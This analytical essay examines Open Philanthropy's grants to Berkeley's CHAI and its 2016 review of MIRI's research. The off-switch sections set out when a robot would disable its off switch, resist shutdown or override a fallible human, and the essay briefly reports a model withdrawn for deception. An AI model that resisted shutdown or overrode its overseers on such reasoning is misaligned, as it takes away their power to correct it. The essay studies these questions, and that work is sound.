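Russell led the centre with seven other professors. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths worked at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Their possible topics included learning human values from text and video, and handling goals with vaguely defined terms such as "health" and "death". They might also study how human values fit together, given that people are inconsistent and have limited time to think.

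The grant came to about $1.11 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for 56 to 74 per cent of the first year's budget, but only about 16 per cent of the eventual one. Russell's other funding was roughly:

- $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute;
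- $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA;
- $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, over ten years.

Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that soon. This is fairly good evidence that CHAI would not have started in 2016 without the grant, though the estimate of what the centre needed came from Russell, who was applying for the grant.

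Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for about $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because competition was stiff and a decision was at least several months away. Waiting would also have gained it little, since even if Russell had won, the two grants together would have provided $1.8 million to $2.1 million a year, which was enough for the first year but far short of $7 million.

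The grant's $1.11 million a year was a large sum for such a small field, about half the combined annual funding of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Why a university centre

A centre at a leading university could directly ease the shortage of senior people that Karnofsky thought was keeping the field small. Professors can admit doctoral students, supervise them for five years and vouch for them when they apply for jobs. Open Philanthropy hoped CHAI would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and would let people already working on the subject give it more time. It also wanted a well-funded centre to establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. Russell, in the statement that Conn published at the launch, also said he hoped to find excellent doctoral students and postdocs and train the researchers who would take the work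 forward.

Open Philanthropy also argued from history. It was still studying how philanthropists had built new academic fields, but its impression was that successful efforts very commonly included new centres. This is weak evidence by itself, because failed efforts may have included them just as often. The argument about careers is better, because it explains how a centre could make a difference.

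The last reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. It also considered him a good communicator, well regarded throughout the field, and thought supporting his work in general was likely to be beneficial. This is close to Karnofsky's advice in *Hits-based Giving* to back strong leaders and leave the details to them, except that Russell was already famous. A lesser-known professor with the same ideas would have had more trouble persuading a sceptical computer science department that the subject was respectable. The drawback was that much of the grant's value depended on Russell's judgement about which research to pursue.

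### A grant without a technical review

Open Philanthropy had discussed funding Russell's work with him several times before 2016, and the talks about a centre became more concrete once AI risk was a priority. It reviewed MIRI's papers the same year but described no similar review in its account of the CHAI grant, although that grant was eleven times as large as MIRI's first.

There were sensible reasons to treat CHAI and MIRI differently. Russell's group sent its papers to leading AI conferences, where anonymous specialists could reject them. MIRI worked outside the universities and asked funders to trust an unusual research programme. CHAI also didn't yet exist, so it had hardly any record to review, and the case for funding it depended more on the people it would train than on any one theorem.

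Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, new and interesting, and seldom whether it will help to prevent a catastrophe decades later. Russell had also earned most of his reputation on other subjects. The main paper behind the centre's approach had been public since June, and Open Philanthropy already had four technical advisers who could have read it in a few days. Any objections they raised probably wouldn't have changed the decision, and shouldn't have, given how much of the case was about building a field. But they would have given Open Philanthropy something to compare CHAI's later work with when it came to renew the grant. Open Philanthropy was justified in giving CHAI a lighter review than MIRI, but its decision to skip the review is harder to defend.

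### Learning what a person wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. This looks like a simple answer to the value alignment problem, since a robot could watch people, learn what they want and then pursue it.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in that plan. First, if a robot copies the reward it infers from a person who makes coffee every morning, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of helping the person get what she wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. The standard method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows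 where the spare coffee is and lets the learner try, even if the first cup is bad.

They therefore described the problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world;
- the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward that depends on the state, the actions and a hidden quantity θ, which stands for the human's preferences;
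- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

Only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They share the same reward, so the robot has a reason to learn about θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

One of their examples involves office supplies. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that started with every value of θ equally likely, and that assumes she is working efficiently, concludes that she probably strongly prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each,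 her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, she raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with two areas of high reward. An efficient demonstration taught the robot little more than where the best spot was. A demonstration designed to teach went through both areas, and the robot learned much more accurately what the human valued.

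The best pair of strategies for two players with private information is usually extremely hard to compute. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. They also proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The problem was still too large for most uses. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the difficulty by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. In their larger problems, the human still taught, and the robot did better by interpreting her actions as teaching.

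CHAI's researchers extended the idea to rewards that people write down. In "inverse reward design", the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted, reliable mainly in the situations they had in mind. If a warehouse robot built this way saw its points jump a hundredfold, it would infer that its designers had probably never considered such a case and act cautiously, rather than conclude that it had done a hundred times as much good.

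### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known early result concerns a machine that can stop people from turning it off. Such a machine could resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so almost any goal gives a capable planner some reason to keep running.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The paper acknowledges support from both CHAI and Open Philanthropy, so it is one of the first results the funder helped to pay for. In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, but is unsure how much the action is worth to her.

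Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, while the human knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (60%) | If the action is worth −10 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0, because she switches it off | 6 |

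Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss she prevents (0.4 × 10). The robot leaves the switch alone because her decision carries information it lacks. If the switch instead shut the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

More generally, the theorem is that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An earlier attempt, involving MIRI researchers, had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. Here the robot's own goal gives it a positive reason to accept human control.

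The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot grows more confident. At 99 per cent confidence that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. At 100 per cent the two are equal, and even a slight chance of human error then makes disabling the switch the better choice for the robot.

### When the human or the model is wrong

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. In the example above, waiting is then worth 6 minus 10 times her error rate, so the robot should wait as long as she errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should override anyone who errs more than 1 per cent of the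 time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs less often as the stakes rise. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they calculated the advantage of waiting as

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs about the action's value, r measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the true value, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's choices follow her real interests. It has less reason to wait if it expects the action to be very good or very bad and she often overrules its best guess.

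Sometimes the robot should act without waiting for the human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken view of itself would treat competent adults the same way. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, the robot's faulty model puts the chance at 99.9 per cent, and the human errs 1 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.98 and waiting 9.89, so it acts without consulting her. In fact acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.9, so the robot loses most of the value it could have had by waiting, and the human loses control when she needs it.

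Russell conceded the point in his *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). A system with a badly chosen starting belief may wrongly become certain of human preferences, and can then resist shutdown. He called the game a partial solution, but said it had still "taken a bite out of" the problem and that researchers could now discuss it by asking which of the paper's assumptions hold. That is a fair defence of the paper as theory, but it doesn't give engineers much reassurance, because the off switch is meant for cases where the robot is mistaken.

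Another weakness is that the human is the robot's only source of information. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5 in the original example. A robot that could disable the switch, find out the true value itself and then decide would expect 6. The result is good if what the robot learns is true, but if it isn't, she can no longer stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation.

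Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, either. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. This could be a serious obstacle, since a company selling a robot has a commercial reason to prefer one that asks less often.

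Later papers made the theory more general without removing these difficulties. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled humans with limited reasoning ability and again found that a machine must be uncertain about what the human wants if it is to leave its off switch enabled. This rules out some dangerous designs, but a machine can be uncertain and still resist being switched off.

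The theory also assumes that designers can choose a robot's goal and its starting beliefs. Nobody writes either into a neural network by hand, and a network trained to act helpfully may not have the goal or the doubts the theory requires. In 2020 Russell said CHAI was only in the first phase of turning the idea into a practical and safe framework.

### The 50 per cent forecast

Open Philanthropy recorded one numerical forecast with the grant. It gave a 50 per cent chance that in two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisers considered reasonably good.

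Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the outcome. The prediction about reputation very probably came true, since it needed only one favourable adviser, and by the summer of 2018 the group had placed papers at several of the most selective AI conferences. It is much less certain that CHAI was spending $2 million a year by August 2018. Spent evenly, the launch grant supplied about $1.11 million a year, so CHAI needed roughly another $890,000 a year from elsewhere, or had to spend the grant faster. The later renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied, but not that CHAI had reached $2 million.

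Outsiders could learn very little about Open Philanthropy's judgement from the outcome of the CHAI forecast. Open Philanthropy uses the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50 per cent, like the CHAI one, scores 0.25 either way. When Open Philanthropy reported on 743 of its forecasts that had come due, the average was 0.217, somewhat better than chance. The CHAI forecast could only have pulled that average towards 0.25.

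Separate forecasts for spending and reputation would have been more useful, because they would have shown which of the two the staff doubted. But neither spending nor reputation was really the purpose of the grant. A prediction about how many students would enter AI safety through CHAI and stay in it would have been closer to that purpose.

### The renewals

In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. It made the main renewal in January 2021, some months before the launch grant was due to end. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, to expand CHAI's research and student training. This figure includes an April 2024 change, which earlier totals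 suggest was an increase of roughly $500,000.

The three grants add up to $17,710,796. The renewal was worth about $2.39 million a year, more than double the rate of the launch grant but only about a third of the $7 million budget Russell once imagined.

By June 2022, CHAI had become heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's contributions up to then at more than $17.1 million, compared with just under $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and slightly more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 per cent of the three funders' combined total, which excludes research agencies and other foundations. It had argued in 2016 that long-term support would help Russell recruit, and that support probably did. But much of the centre could have closed if Open Philanthropy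 had changed its mind.

### What CHAI produced

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five. Its annual workshop had grown from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. That is encouraging, although CHAI chose most of its guests on the recommendation of earlier guests, who were presumably already keen on the subject.

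Four former students feature prominently in Russell's 2020 report, and their histories are a better test of the grant than the totals. Dorsa Sadigh, later a professor at Stanford, came to CHAI from another Berkeley laboratory through a collaboration with Dragan and finished her doctorate in 2017. Jaime Fernández Fisac, later at Princeton, became interested through a course Russell taught in spring 2016, before the centre existed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later at MIT, was already first author of the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. CHAI may well have helped these three, but they would probably have had good careers in related work without it.

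Rohin Shah is the clearest success. He was studying the theory of programming languages when he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in the autumn of 2017. He started a weekly newsletter on alignment research that had over 1,700 subscribers by 2020, and then joined DeepMind as a research scientist. Open Philanthropy had hoped that capable researchers would change fields, as Shah did, because they had somewhere to go. A few similar cases would do much to justify the launch grant.

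Six researchers left CHAI in the 18 months to the end of 2021 for DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise, according to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022). Four more students finished in the following report year. Their destinations included DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon University and FAR.ai, a new AI safety research company.

CHAI published 54 papers in those 18 months and another 32 in the year to April 2023. These counts overstate the work on catastrophic risk, because they include studies of robot planning, social media and ordinary reinforcement learning by people connected with the centre. Some of that work may still be useful for safety. In one striking result, which had little to do with cooperative games, CHAI researchers and their collaborators beat superhuman Go programs with what Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*,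 called a silly strategy that no human would fall for. The programs had a weakness that nobody had noticed in normal play.

Russell also presented the centre's ideas to a general audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which by his account reached tens of millions of people. The new edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, explains the dangers of giving machines fixed objectives and covers most of CHAI's early technical work. It may have introduced more young researchers to the subject than everything else CHAI did. Russell would probably have revised the textbook without the grant, though he might have had less research to include.

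He reported that his involvement had been instrumental in getting recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, treated as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. Almost all of this record comes from CHAI's own reports to its supporters, which were written to show the centre at its best. The claims about influence are much harder to check than the papers and the jobs.

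### CHAI in 2025 and 2026

CHAI's main grant, renewed in 2021, was due to run until about the beginning of 2026, and it is unclear what replaced that money. CHAI was still active in September 2026, but the latest annual report on its website covered the year to May 2023. A centre that has received nearly $18 million from one donor should publish something more recent, particularly since the case for funding it was about long-term results.

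Russell remained a prominent critic of how companies build AI. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he also said he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People had taken it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what humans want, which he considered unattainable.

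The robot in the off-switch game is safe because it doesn't know exactly what the human wants. A machine certain it was perfectly aligned would have no reason to accept correction. CHAI's stated aim was to turn AI research as a whole away from machines with fixed objectives, and ten years after the launch its founder still had to explain why that was necessary.

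## The technical review of MIRI's research and MIRI's reply, 2016

Before deciding whether to fund MIRI, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's research was. MIRI had made technical research its main activity in 2013. Most of this research belonged to a programme called Agent Foundations, which used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should think, make decisions and trust itself. The work did not fit neatly into any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy knew few people who clearly had the background to judge it. It therefore asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and had specialists examine them in detail.

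### How the review worked

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months:

- *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar (2015);
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy;
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016);
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016);
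- a result that MIRI had not yet written up, which became *Logical Induction* (2016).

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper is about software that reasons about its own proofs. The other four are about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity follows from logic but would take too long to compute.

The selection leaned towards work by newer MIRI staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. A large grant would have let MIRI hire more people, so Open Philanthropy wanted to see what recent recruits could do. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have helped to write, since he was one of the technical advisers judging MIRI.

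Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outsiders, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. By its own account, one outsider reviewed the HOL paper and two reviewed each of the others, which makes seven reviews from eight people. Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference. No outsider reviewed the unwritten result, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, heard it in person and wrote their own reviews.

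Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the different roles of the advisers and the outsiders in an email to MIRI, which Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. The outsiders would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers would assess whether such work could reduce the risks of AI.

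Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. After the reviews came in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss them.

Readers can check only part of this, because Open Philanthropy published nine of what must have been about 17 reviews. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by outsiders and four by advisers. One of the four advisers did not give permission to publish, and the reviews of Kosoy's draft and the unwritten result stayed private.

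### A program that trusts its own proofs

Suppose an AI system will replace its own code only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same logic, the old version must prove that its own logic never proves anything false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents this, because no consistent logical system of reasonable strength can prove its own consistency. One adviser gave the example of an operating system that may rewrite any of its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

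Fallenstein and Kumar worked with HOL, a family of programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. They put a copy of HOL inside HOL. Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in the inner copy is true in all its models, which are mathematical structures where its axioms hold. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model whose objects match those of the outer system, so a statement proved in the inner copy is also true in the outer system.

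The outer system also has to assume that an extraordinarily large infinite set, called a strongly inaccessible cardinal, exists. The inner system cannot use the same assumption to trust a further copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by assuming a hierarchy of such sets. A system that assumes four can trust the proofs of a successor that assumes three, which can trust one that assumes two, and so on. The trust eventually ends, but the designer can choose how many replacements it lasts for.

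MIRI wanted to try this in real software because it worried that theory alone would give it a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties were. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work revealed difficulties that had not been obvious from the theory.

The external reviewer was impressed, and estimated that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer thought one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but that the conceptual decisions were less predictable. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a tower of self-trust of any chosen depth in a general-purpose proof system. The reviewer also found the paper exceptionally well written.

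The same reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which any such program would need. As a next step, the reviewer wanted them to apply the method to a specific piece of software, in a way that programmers who had never used a proof assistant would find useful.

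Neither adviser thought AI would face this problem. One expected that a system reasoning with probabilities could judge its own reliability from evidence, much as people do. This adviser also thought engineers would train AI systems to reason well and test whether they did, without a principled theory of how they reasoned. The adviser still rated the paper about as promising as other safety proposals, because the case for its relevance was unusually strong if one accepted its assumptions. The other adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research. They thought even a theorem-proving AI could probably manage with a fixed number of extra trust axioms, or by replacing one component at a time.

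Soares answered that MIRI hoped to push the people who verify software towards tools that could handle self-modifying programs, and did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers. He said MIRI had tried the component-by-component approach and found that it did not help. Using a fixed number of axioms did help in a sense, but he thought it left the underlying gap in the theory of reasoning. He also argued that a rule of thumb will probably work badly if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

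That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the assumption that the rule of thumb approximates a formal method. As Soares noted, people trust their own reasoning most of the time without having solved Gödel's problem. Trained systems might do the same, in which case this obstacle would be less urgent, though the systems could still be unsafe.

### The chance that a distant digit of pi is 7

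Ordinary probability theory works well for uncertainty about the weather but badly for uncertainty about mathematics. Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up. Every digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must give the statement "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. Nobody knows which is correct, so a sensible person would say about 10 per cent.

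Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a program whose estimates improve the longer it runs. Write Mₙ(φ) for its estimate, at stage n, of the probability that φ is true. It isn't enough for the estimates to become coherent in the end, since the program could guess wildly about every computation until it had finished running it. They therefore required it to notice patterns sooner. They called a list of statements "quickly computable" if some program can write out the nth statement in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. Their criterion, inductive coherence, has three conditions as n grows:

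- The estimate for a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each statement in a quickly computable list provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to a limit.
- If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true at every n, and all three lists are quickly computable, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

They proved that if a fast method can list theorems, such a program must eventually give the listed theorems a probability close to 1. This holds even if the theorems' shortest proofs grow too quickly for anyone to find them in time.

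For the 10ⁿth digit of pi, where n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, exactly one of the ten statements "it is 0" to "it is 9" is true. The criterion therefore requires the ten estimates to eventually add up to about 1, but it does not require each to be about 10 per cent. A program that gave 7 a probability of 91 per cent and every other digit 1 per cent would also have the right total. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged this in their conclusion. Separate work could produce the 10 per cent estimates, but they did not yet know how to combine it with the criterion. An external reviewer described the paper as trying to achieve both the 10 per cent estimates and the correct total, but it achieved only the total.

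They also gave a program that meets the criterion. It draws random programs, treats their output as mathematical claims, and accepts any claim that doesn't contradict the axioms or the claims it has already accepted. The probability it assigns to a statement is the chance that it accepts that statement. Searching for contradictions is slow, and an external reviewer pointed out that the running time is double-exponential in n. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps at stage n, the program takes about 4 billion steps at stage 5 and about 10³⁰⁸ at stage 10.

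This reviewer, who was working on a related topic, thought the theorems seemed correct but did not find the results particularly interesting. The reviewer objected that a person who had to decide quickly could not know how close an early estimate was to the final one. The reviewer also saw no reason to prefer these conditions to others, and no obvious way to include prior beliefs. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer concluded that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer found the general area exciting.

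The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new program gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares accepted that criticism. Neither external reviewer estimated how hard the results would have been to derive, as one left the question blank and the other felt unable to judge.

On running time, Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing theories of ideal reasoning were uncomputable, meaning no program could carry them out, however long it ran. To him, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. This is a fair defence of the paper as a first step, because theorists often solve an ideal case before a realistic one, but it is not evidence that the later steps will succeed.

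The adviser whose review is public objected that the criterion concerned what a system would do eventually. An inductively coherent system could treat a false statement as certain today, as long as it would correct itself with more time. A system that misses some patterns can also be perfectly safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning that tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers found this fault, designed double Q-learning to correct it, and got better performance from modern systems. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected the field to do it without MIRI's help. The adviser thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result.

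### Predictions with ever longer delays

Garrabrant and colleagues took another approach to logical uncertainty. They considered a program that uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones, which take longer and longer to finish. The program draws on a pool of forecasters and has to learn which are reliable. The usual method is to compare their total losses, where a loss is the penalty for an inaccurate prediction.

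Their main example shows how this can fail. Someone tosses a fair coin that every forecaster must predict once, then a coin they must predict 10 times, then one they must predict 100 times, and so on. They learn nothing about a coin until they have made all their predictions about it. An honest forecaster always gives heads a 50 per cent chance, and a gambler always gives it 100 per cent. The penalty is the square of the error, so the honest forecaster loses 0.25 each time and the gambler loses either 0 or 1. Suppose the first four coins land tails, tails, heads, tails:

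| After | Predictions so far | Honest forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 2 (tails) | 11 | 2.75 | 11 |
| Coin 3 (heads) | 111 | 27.75 | 11 |
| Coin 4 (tails) | 1,111 | 277.75 | 1,011 |

The honest forecaster is right to say 50 per cent every time, but the gambler looks much better after coin 3, and will again whenever a new coin lands heads, because the total mostly reflects the latest coin, however long the contest lasts.

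The proposed solution, an algorithm called EvOp, compares two forecasters on far fewer predictions. After counting one prediction, it waits for the result before counting another, so each coin counts at most once. The gambler then loses an average of 0.5 per coin, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster, and the difference eventually becomes clear. If the pool contains a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions about some series, EvOp's predictions for that series converge on them. Garrabrant and colleagues said that EvOp was impractical and that they could guarantee only an extremely slow rate of learning.

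Both external reviewers were critical. One found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem. At an important step, the authors applied a bound for a number fixed in advance to one that depended on the random outcomes. The reviewer could not confirm the theorem, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, published clarifications, and the revised paper applies the bound to each possible value separately and adds up the results, much as the reviewer had suggested.

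The outsiders also disagreed about how hard the work was. The one who found the gaps thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, but might need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive them in "a day or two". The longer estimate seems more reliable, because the person who gave it had worked through the proof in detail and seen how easily it could go wrong, but even a month or two is a short time for a noteworthy result.

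Soares answered one technical objection well. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the authors had not used the simplest standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its loss. Soares replied that this method fails on the coin example. If a loss of L multiplies a forecaster's weight by e^(−L), the gambler outweighs the honest forecaster by about 19 million to one after coin 3, just before a fair coin is tossed.

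The reviewer who gave the shorter estimate doubted that the coin example showed anything wrong with the standard measure of performance. Whether it does depends on how the measure is defined. The honest forecaster has the lowest expected loss, so no rival chosen in advance does better on average. But it does much worse than whichever rival happened to get lucky, and the paper's formula measures that gap. Soares didn't contest the point. He called the review quite good, agreed with almost all of it, and accepted that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

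A harder objection was that the paper assumed away much of the problem. According to the public adviser review, it is hardly surprising that a program can learn to follow a forecaster in the pool that is already ideal for both long and short computations. An external reviewer thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a theory meant for reasoners who lack it. Soares accepted that the assumptions were very strong, but said that without them the program would have little chance of learning anything in such a general setting.

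The adviser thought somebody should study logical uncertainty but rated this paper towards the bottom of the scale for safety. They recommended what they called a very biased selection of alternatives, including work by Christiano and Steinhardt. Both men were among the four advisers and the review is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the adviser was recommending their own research.

### The verdicts

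Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might support. It was especially tentative about the second conclusion, and some advisers thought that versions of the agenda could be very valuable if pursued well.

The advisers and the outside reviewers broadly agreed on the quality of MIRI's research. They found it "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

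The best-known judgement came from the advisers alone, who thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce all the reviewed work in one to three years, and that one with a supervisor would be substantially faster. The time estimate is roughly consistent with the external reviewers' estimates of under a year for the HOL paper and two months or less for the paper on delays. The comparison is less apt as a measure of skill, because very few graduate students could have started the HOL project. It also covers only the five results under review, and MIRI had published other work in those 18 months.

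Open Philanthropy based its judgment of the research's relevance entirely on the views of the advisers and its staff. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial, and some thought the problems worthwhile but very difficult. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

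If Karnofsky's minimum estimate of 10 per cent was about right, the advisers' strongest objection did not apply to the other 90 per cent of cases. But early work mattered least in those cases, and progress in deep learning since 2016 has made the advisers' condition look much more likely.

Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He had thought about the relevant topics for longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the value alignment problem better than the others and see more clearly how MIRI could help with it. He had worked with MIRI, which could also have made him more sympathetic. The published reviews are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how far his assessments differed from his colleagues'.

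### What Soares and Yudkowsky said beforehand

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they came in, so that Open Philanthropy would know better what to make of them. Soares replied with probabilities for each paper, warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard. His forecasts for the external reviewers can be set beside the results:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Result |
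|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Strong praise from its only external reviewer |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer uninterested, one lukewarm |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisers, and unpublished |

He had given the paper that won the most praise only a 10 per cent chance of a good review. He expected most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel. The miss is less surprising because he made four such forecasts. If they were independent and each paper got a single verdict, the chance that at least one would be "good" was 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.75), or about 50 per cent.

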